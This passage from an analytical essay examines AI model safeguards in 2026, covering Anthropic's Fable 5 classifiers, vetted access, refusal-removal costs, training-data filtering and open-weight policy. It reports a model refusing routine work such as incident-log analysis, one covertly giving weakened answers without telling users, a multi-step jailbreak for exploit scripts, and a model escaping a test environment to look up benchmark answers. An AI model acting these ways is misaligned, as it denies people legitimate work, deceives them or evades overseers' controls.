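The classifiers flagged many requests that Anthropic's list would have allowed. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, complained that the system treated a request for secure code as security work and gave a weaker answer, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). He thought it was reacting to keywords. When a journalist asked Fable 5 how misinformation about cancer spreads online, Claude promptly switched to Opus 4.8, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

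*It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also includes several bug reports from customers. One customer reported that a classifier had fired in a session where the user had typed only "hello". Others couldn't get help with a résumé for an application security job or with laboratory management software. Public complaints overrepresent the most absurd mistakes, so the error rate can't be estimated from them. But Anthropic didn't dispute that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, and it had warned customers at launch that the safeguards would be frustrating.

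The blocks also made the model hard to evaluate. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organizations that couldn't test it fully because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some withheld their private test questions because of a separate safeguard, Anthropic's policy of keeping the data for 30 days.

#### The limit that users couldn't see

Another safeguard caused more anger than any of these, though Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. When Fable 5 detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the model's safety document, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

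Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who had argued in 2023 that licensing AI would concentrate power, objected that Anthropic was reserving its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging other people's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the case that AI safety was hype meant to justify monopoly. Christiano similarly feared that people irritated by safeguards would turn against alignment itself.

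Anthropic apologized within a day or so and kept the limit but made it visible, with flagged requests going openly to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether. He also quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limit: people can probe a visible safeguard until they find its edges, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. The protest therefore made Anthropic open about the limit, but probably also led to more false alarms.

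### Nineteen days off the market

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to both versions of the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The order barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

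The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who received a copy of the research from Anthropic, said the researchers had asked Claude models to review code with known flaws. In her account, reported by CyberScoop, Fable 5 first refused, and the researchers then used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts for testing patches. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the incident down, but Moussouris's description supports its account.

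The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes security leaders' alarm at the episode. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," said Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. Anthropic now had more to lose from a weak safeguard than from an overly strict one. Excessive strictness brought complaints and perhaps some cancellations, but the company had lost nineteen days of sales over a small hole in a safeguard. A cautious company would respond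 by making its safeguards stricter.

OpenAI faced similar pressure when the government at first asked it to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could give assurances about its hacking safeguards. A requirement that applies to every American developer is close to the enforced standard that Leike thought would let companies bear an alignment tax, but it does not bind Chinese developers.

### Fewer false alarms, and one dropped limit

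Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch, then loosened the biology safeguards on August 7. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules for what counts as dangerous, with advice from outside experts, then produced new training examples and retrained it. Fable 5 could then interpret a patient's lab results or help a student learn biology. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules to a weaker model, so Anthropic conceded that it wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. The remaining cases are harder because legitimate research can involve dangerous material. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood pressure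 drug captopril came from studying toxic parts of snake venom.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the model's hacking safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, and that users of the company's coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of that improvement came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in software, though it still can't write exploits or do penetration tests. In July, Anthropic had wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model could find, but it apparently gave up much of that limit.

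The biology change relaxes the safeguards harmlessly, because it mostly helps patients, students and doctors, and the safeguards still cover dangerous subjects. Letting the model find vulnerabilities removes some protection, since an attacker can use the same list of flaws. Anthropic would reply that defenders gain more because they can fix whatever they find, and most security professionals agree.

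Anthropic's reasoning about vulnerabilities could still weaken its safeguards gradually. The company judges a hacking ability partly by how far it exceeds what other available models can do. Each time a competitor releases a capable model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic has less reason to block the same work, even if it has lost no customers. This reasoning is sound for any one company, because a refusal achieves little when the answer is freely available elsewhere. But when every company reasons this way, their safeguards drift toward those of the least careful capable developer.

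#### What the safeguards cost in performance

The September release also provides an unusually clean measure of the performance tax, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the safeguards lowered the score by about 8%. That is near the 10% that Leike thought might be prohibitive, although he measured the tax in extra computing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, so a customer who left Anthropic for OpenAI over this loss would have been using a much weaker coding model.

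The comparison looks worse for the original Fable 5 on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks in which any task interrupted by the safeguards counted as a failure. Fable 5 scored 17.1%, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6% and Anthropic's Opus 5 at 26.9%. Anthropic didn't say how many tasks the safeguards interrupted, so it's unclear whether they account for the difference. Automated jobs are particularly vulnerable to interruptions, though, because one blocked step can ruin all the work that depends on it.

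### Hugging Face's switch to GLM 5.2

In July 2026 a rogue AI agent built on OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff wanted to use AI to work out what the attacker had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and malicious code. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused.

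Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Anthropic's published list of uses its classifiers should not block includes log analysis and incident response, so any refusal by a Claude model was a mistake by the company's own standard. That mistake is easy to make when the log consists largely of hacking commands.

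Z.ai had launched GLM 5.2 a month earlier as its main model, and Hugging Face didn't report using a version modified to remove refusals. The case is therefore evidence of demand for a capable model outside a provider's control, but only weak evidence of demand for an unrestricted one. Safety classifiers usually run on the developer's servers and don't come with downloaded weights, so anyone who runs GLM 5.2 on their own hardware gets only whatever refusals Z.ai trained into it.

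Hugging Face advised other security teams to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an attack, both to avoid being locked out by safeguards and to keep stolen passwords and attack data in-house. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

#### Sacks's argument

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but he was also speaking from recent experience.

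Sacks bases his advice on the erosion claim. His argument is strongest where an open-weight model can do the same job as a commercial one. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites two security evaluations in which GLM 5.2 performed about as well as leading American models. If an attacker can already download that ability, blocking it in a commercial model mostly inconveniences defenders. But Fable 5 was more capable than the American models GLM 5.2 was compared with, and his argument does not justify dropping limits on what only Fable 5 could do.

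Attackers also pose as defenders. Soni and Singh report that in recent breaches, attackers passed off their requests to models as legitimate security work, which makes developers reluctant to relax safeguards. Chinese models are affected too. In August, Z.ai restricted its next model, GLM-5.3, to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Researchers had just found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Others evidently got access to GLM-5.3 before long, since Abliteration.ai later offered a modified version.

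Hugging Face's decision directly cost the commercial developers very little, because it involved one job and a company, like the novelist in the earlier example, can send elsewhere only the work that is blocked. The advice to other security teams matters more, because a team that has already installed and tested an open-weight model can switch much more easily the next time a commercial model refuses.

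### Vetted access

Anthropic's main approach for professionals is to check who they are instead of relying only on the request. A penetration tester can show a business registration, a professional certificate and permission from the system's owner. If an AI developer can verify these, it can lift a limit for the tester and keep it for everyone else.

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered only its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic expanded the program to include Mythos and divided it into three levels (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

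| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

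Defense Access would have covered Hugging Face's log analysis, but two days is a long wait during an attack, so security teams have to apply in advance. Individuals must submit a government identity document and may also have to submit a live selfie. Organizations seeking Red Team Access need proof of their security work, background checks and tight control over the devices they use. These conditions guard against criminals using stolen accounts to get access that was approved for someone else.

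Applying to Red Team Access is worthwhile for a firm with plenty of blocked work. If ten testers each lose an hour a week to refusals, at $100 an hour, the firm loses $52,000 a year, while a 40-hour application costs $4,000. A freelance tester who loses the same hour a week would save $5,200 a year with access, but can't apply. The program therefore lowers the cost of safeguards most for established companies, and leaves freelancers and amateurs with the strongest reason to use an open-weight model.

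Anthropic may also exclude from the program any organization that it can't verify or that mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Work for clients needs separate approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products in which customers write their own prompts. A company selling an AI security assistant that takes customers' prompts still has to build it on another model or accept the ordinary limits.

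OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber. Nexairi describes OpenAI's approach as a vetted pilot with less public disclosure than Project Glasswing. Z.ai also planned vetting for GLM-5.3, so three competing developers in two countries chose this approach within a few months of one another.

#### How well vetting works

There is little evidence on results. Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it approves, how often approved users are still refused, or how often they misuse the access. Ridge Security (2026) says that Anthropic verified it in May and that its researchers can now do exploitation work that Claude restricts by default. This confirms that a specialist firm can get access, but the source is a page promoting the firm's own product.

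Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and warns that approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the limits hinder legitimate defenders despite the special programs. Biologists have waited longer. Anthropic promised them a program at the June launch but had enrolled only the first participants by September. At that time Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations, so a hospital or security team in Germany, for example, could not use it.

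Still, people who wait weeks in the backlog for permission to use a restricted model evidently value it more than an open-weight model they could download the same day.

### Whether safeguards cost developers customers

The most direct testimony comes from Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, "in part" because of its safety interventions, but he gave no numbers (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). People who use a routing service are already inclined to spread their work among suppliers, and Perla earns money when they do.

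Anthropic's behavior is better evidence, because the company can see which customers leave. It presented Fable 5.1 as an answer to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Typical costs fell by about 25%. Eligible business customers no longer had to let Anthropic keep their data, and would later get a system that stores it on their own cloud servers. A company doesn't normally give up so much within three months of a launch unless the complaints threaten revenue. However, Anthropic made all three changes on the same day, so a later jump in sales wouldn't show which of them had mattered.

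Price was probably the largest factor for most customers. Suppose two customers each use Fable 5 for $100,000 worth of work, and a session loses half its value when safeguards trigger a fallback to a weaker model. An ordinary customer with fallbacks in 5% of sessions would lose $2,500, while a security firm with fallbacks in 80% would lose $40,000. A 25% discount on a $100,000 bill would save either one $25,000, which is ten times the ordinary customer's loss but well below the security firm's.

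No public figure for revenue or usage since June seems to isolate the effect of the safeguards, and it would be hard to produce one. Fable 5 was on sale for three days, was suspended for nineteen and returned with a stricter classifier. Anthropic had also planned from the start to charge subscribers separately for it after an introductory period, because it expected more demand than it could serve. Any dip in use that summer could reflect the suspension, the charges or a shortage of computing power. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July also gave customers another reason to consider other models.

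#### Why companies choose open-weight models

A November investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) is more useful because it looked at companies that had adopted Chinese open-weight models. The committees concluded that cost, customization and performance close to the best models were driving adoption. That finding does not include refusals among the causes.

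The committees studied Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Answering a guest's question about late check-in doesn't require a model that will discuss malware.

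The timing also counts against safeguards as the explanation. The committees opened their investigation in April, two months before Fable 5 came out, so its classifiers can't have caused the trend that prompted the investigation. Three companies are a small sample, and the committees call them illustrative. The committees were also arguing for American open-weight models that could compete on price and performance, which may have drawn their attention to those causes. But they didn't blame safeguards in their main finding on adoption, even though doing so would have suited critics such as Sacks.

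Demand for customization partly overlaps with demand for fewer limits, because a company that wants weaker refusals can describe the work as customization. Anthropic kept customers' data to catch misuse, so a bank that chose an open-weight model to keep its records private would also have been avoiding a safeguard, even if Claude had never refused any of its requests.

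## Attempts to make removal harder

Anthropic could tighten and loosen Fable 5's safeguards throughout 2026 because the classifiers ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes its weights can't do that, so it has to build any protection into the model before release. Developers, hosting sites and lawmakers can all try to make removal harder, but the burden falls on different people in each case.

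### Refusing and not knowing

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so an edit costing a few dollars can restore access to it. Developers have tried training finished models to resist such edits, but this failed in TamperBench. They can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Someone who then removes the refusals gets a model that complies but lacks the knowledge to answer. They have to find good training material and train the model on the subject themselves.

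### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied which documents were in the training data. They first searched each document for terms from a list of suspect words. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep those it judged harmless, which took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total.

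To avoid working with real weapons information, O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on safer subjects related to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology.

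The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtering withstood this, whereas earlier defenses had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't add the knowledge either, so a company that adapts a filtered model to answer billing questions shouldn't accidentally undo the protection.

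Each run of the attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which comes to $136 at $4 an hour per processor, less than Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more. They think the main obstacle is getting the training text. The WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars plus a lot of experts' time. That would be at least a hundred times the cost of removing refusals.

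However, once someone publishes such a dataset, or a model trained on it, other attackers can use it without repeating the work. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, which would have given an attacker a head start.

#### Supplying the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a method applied after the main training to scramble how a model processes a dangerous subject, was better at preventing this but lacked the strengths of filtering.

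| Safeguard | Fine-tuning on related text | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed | Held | Failed |
| Both safeguards | Held | Held | Failed |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. This is a fair argument when the passage contains the whole answer, but it is weaker when the passage is a technical paper that the person couldn't follow without help, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers. AI agents can also search the web for the passage.

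#### Knowledge and behavior

Filtering training data seems to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model but not to prevent harmful behavior. Two other groups filtered out toxic and harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because virology depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special facts to be abusive or comply with a harmful request.

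If so, filtering can do little about most of the uses people advertise for unrestricted models, since a model can learn erotic role-play from ordinary fiction. Filtering is best suited to information about weapons, which few customers want and which could do the most harm. A hobbyist who writes interactive fiction has no reason to switch models because one lacks virology information. The developer needs a little extra computing, and filtering mainly hurts vaccine researchers who need the missing information.

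Customers are much less willing to accept filtering that removes something they want, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion 2.0. A biology filter that weakened a model's medical advice would probably cause similar complaints. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests would have picked up every side effect of dropping 8% of the documents.

#### Follow-up work in 2026

The Deep Ignorance models were small and never trained as assistants, so it wasn't clear whether filtering would still work on larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, according to a summary in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining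 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

Rathi and Radford also suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and teach the missing material to a second version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for the developer and still quite expensive for an attacker. It only works if the second version stays private, so it suits closed models better than open ones.

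*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering out text on an unwanted subject. It alternates ordinary training with steps that deliberately make the model worse at predicting such text. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons research. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model that was only filtered to predict them as well as an unfiltered model. If an attacker's main problem is finding suitable text, needing 20 times as much of it is a much bigger obstacle than slower training steps.

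Developers of biological models have already adopted filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. But other researchers have improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing viral genomes. Public databases hold plenty of this data, so an attacker doesn't need to hire experts to produce it. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard the missing data is to get, which varies greatly between fields.

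### Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of these experiments used a model that anyone would choose for daily work. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October 2026, has around 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many as the Deep Ignorance models. Moonshot left security material out of part of the model's training and published the effect on its hacking ability.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account. The model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. The company traced this to security content in a general collection of training text and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding material. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained with the security material left in, using a test of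 real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points on K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's safer model is still far better at hacking than the one it released in July.

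The drop looks larger if you count failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. These rates are for three attempts at each task, and an attacker could partly make up for the loss by trying more times. If all attempts had the same chance of success, the version without the cuts would succeed on 54% of them and the released one on 43%. A fourth attempt would then raise the released model's success rate to 89%, close to the other version's 90.5% after three. But some tasks are much harder than others, and extra attempts may not help with those.

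K3.1 Pro is also a weaker test of filtering than it first appears. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with further training, so it was built on a model that had already learned from whatever security material was in K3's original data. The comparison also doesn't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. The fine-tuning might be cheap, because security researchers often publish detailed write-ups of flaws. In biology, retraining was expensive because good text was scarce.

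#### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot still took the unusual step of publishing a number that made its own product look worse than DeepSeek's at a skill some customers pay for. If Leike was right about how easily customers switch, Moonshot should have lost some of them as a result.

There is no sign that it did. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The model cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) expected it to become the best open-weight model as soon as Moonshot published the weights. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), it was 93 days behind the best closed models in early December, while Amazon's new Ergo was 177 days behind.

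Those figures measure quality, but no public figures show how many people use K3.1 Pro or how many more would have used it without the cuts. A customer who switched to DeepSeek for its hacking ability would gain less than five points on Moonshot's test, which seems too little to justify the move. The cuts were so narrow that most users probably never noticed them, and this may be why Moonshot could accept them. Its decision is evidence that a developer will accept a small loss, though we can infer very little from it about whether one would accept a large loss.

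Any of several pressures besides conscience could also have made Moonshot's managers want a model that was less capable at hacking. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin adds that the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August by escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

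#### A standard that moves

Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It defends K3.1 Pro by saying that the model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. By that standard, Moonshot can release models with more hacking skill whenever closed models improve.

The comparison has a problem because the developer of a closed model can enforce its safeguards. Fable 5.1 still can't write exploits for ordinary customers. An open-weight model with the same skill has only its refusals, which anyone can try to remove.

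The standard also interacts badly with Anthropic's, which gives Anthropic less reason to block a hacking skill once other available models offer it. Suppose a closed model acquires a new skill in January and its developer blocks it for most customers. In April, an open-weight developer releases a model with the same skill, which it considers acceptable because the closed model had it first. By May, the closed developer has little reason to keep blocking a skill that anyone can download. The safeguard is lost without either company breaking its own rule or losing a customer.

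### Testing before release

Moonshot's comparison shows how the cuts affected the model it released, but not whether an outsider could reverse them or remove the model's refusals. Hardly any developer publishes findings on this, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss remains the main exception. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

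This is partly because nobody has settled how to do the tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists evaluating models under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. A developer that tries one method and fails to remove its own safeguards learns little about what thousands of hobbyists will manage over the following year. If it succeeds, the result makes its own product look bad.

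Governments can test models too, but so far they have mostly had to do it after release. The American and British evaluators of K3 hardly needed to consider safeguard removal, since the safeguards didn't prevent the model from attempting attacks. The model's limited skill kept the danger down. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that reassurance based on a model's limited skill can go out of date within a few months.

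### What hosts allow

Hosting sites can make models with their refusals removed harder to find, though they can't make the removal itself harder. Hugging Face's content policy forbids unlawful or deliberately deceptive content, sexual content "created without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors. These rules concern what a model produces or what people use it for, so a model doesn't obviously break any of them just by never refusing. The site hosts thousands of such models, openly labeled.

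#### Civitai's ban

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, went further in May 2025 by banning models of real people, most of whom were female celebrities. It did so under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* explains that the processors didn't want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models.

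Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Users organized on the chat service Discord, wrote software to copy models in batches, and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. They gave the copies bland names such as "Test model" so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and follow a link to the copy.

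About a tenth of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face. The real survival rate is probably higher, because people may have kept others on their own computers or uploaded them elsewhere. Users also had the most reason to save the popular models. But to find the archived models, users now had to know that the archive existed, whereas before they could find them on Civitai. In the earlier inequality, this raises H, the inconvenience of using a modified model, but doesn't change R, the cost of making one. I suspect this deters casual users far more than determined ones.

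The payment companies could force the change because Civitai needed them to process its users' payments. Hugging Face is worth $4.5 billion, and its investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a threat to cut off payment processing would presumably put much less pressure on it.

#### Enforcement on Hugging Face

Transformer followed up a week later, in July 2025, with *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Reporters found dozens of models made explicitly to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, including one that showed a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. The models clearly broke Hugging Face's rules. The company removed some after the reporters sent it a list of links, but left others up and didn't ban the people who had uploaded most of them. Its spokeswoman asked anyone who knew of such content to report it.

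A year later, Hugging Face still hosted many similar tools, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* (2026). Most of the users identified in the first investigation still had accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI Forensics, the group that had studied Grok's images, found that seven of nine image-editing models on Hugging Face would produce fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards. The findings drew attention from regulators in the EU and Britain.

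Under this system, Hugging Face does very little of the searching. Journalists, researchers and the women in the pictures do most of it, and when they succeed, they get one copy taken down while others remain. Language models without refusals face even less enforcement because they have no identifiable victim to complain.

### What the law requires

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on their providers, who must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarize the training data. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Providers of the most powerful models, including open-weight ones, must also assess and reduce serious risks, presumably including the risk that someone will remove the safeguards.

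A person who modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing that went into the original model. The Deep Ignorance attack used 305 million tokens on models trained with 550 billion, or about 0.06%. Removing refusals takes much less than that, and abliteration involves no training at all. The threshold makes sense as a way to avoid burdening every small company that adapts a model, but it also means that nobody who merely removes refusals will take on a provider's duties.

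The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires hosts to let people report illegal content, which can include child abuse material and, in many cases, sexual deepfakes. A language model that answers every question is probably not illegal content in itself. The new EU ban on tools that digitally undress people comes closer to regulating a kind of modified model, but it targets one form of abuse.

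#### The United States and China

When Transformer investigated Hugging Face in July 2025, sharing nonconsensual sexual images was illegal in both the US and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but it doesn't require them to remove the model that produced the image.

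California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, including harm from copies that other people had modified. Responsibility would have passed to the person who modified a model only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for a copy whose refusals someone had removed for $200. This would have given Meta, for example, a strong reason to make removal harder or to stop publishing its largest models. The governor vetoed the bill. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require safeguards that survive modification.

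China's draft export controls would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If officials decide that publishing weights counts as exporting them, Chinese developers may have to do much more than Moonshot did. The draft was still open for comment in late October.

None of these laws and proposals mentions removal tools such as Heretic or makes it an offense to remove a model's refusals. People who make or run these tools can still break other laws, for example by producing child abuse images.

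### The case against stricter rules

Defenders of open models argue that restrictions would hurt the people who protect computer systems. Moonshot says that open weights let more organizations inspect their own software, including old programs that nobody has checked for years. Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 in July, which Fortune (2026) also reported, is a good example. The argument is strong for hacking, because defenders can fix the flaws they find, but it doesn't apply as easily to biology, because nobody can quickly fix weaknesses in the human immune system.

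Another objection to filtering training data is that censors can use the same methods. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a simple keyword filter can remove a historical event from training data as easily as it removes a pathogen. More advanced filters can remove viewpoints. Someone who filters or manipulates public data can also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. Users can spot a refusal and complain about it, but they may mistake a gap in a model's knowledge for ordinary ignorance. Filtering is hard to undo, which makes it a good safeguard but would also make it a good tool for censorship. Rules that required filtering would need to specify exactly what developers should leave out and let outsiders check.

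A ban on removal tools would also hinder safety researchers, who depend on them. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by studying how models work inside, and Hossain and colleagues could test defenses only by attacking them. An exemption for research could help universities and large companies, but probably not the independent developers who do much of this work. People in other countries could still distribute the tools, and anyone who already has a copy would keep it.

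The strongest reply is that mistakes with open weights are permanent. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports. The institute also estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Moonshot's argument that skills should spread gradually relies on that gap, because it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Even seven months is not very long to do that in software that few people maintain.

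These objections apply much more to bans and compulsory filtering than to a requirement that developers try to remove their own safeguards and publish the results. Such a requirement wouldn't restrict researchers' tools or remove knowledge from models. It would cost a large developer little compared with training the model, and OpenAI has already shown that a company can do it before release. Small developers would find it harder, and publishing the results could show attackers which methods work, although hobbyists have usually worked that out soon after each release.
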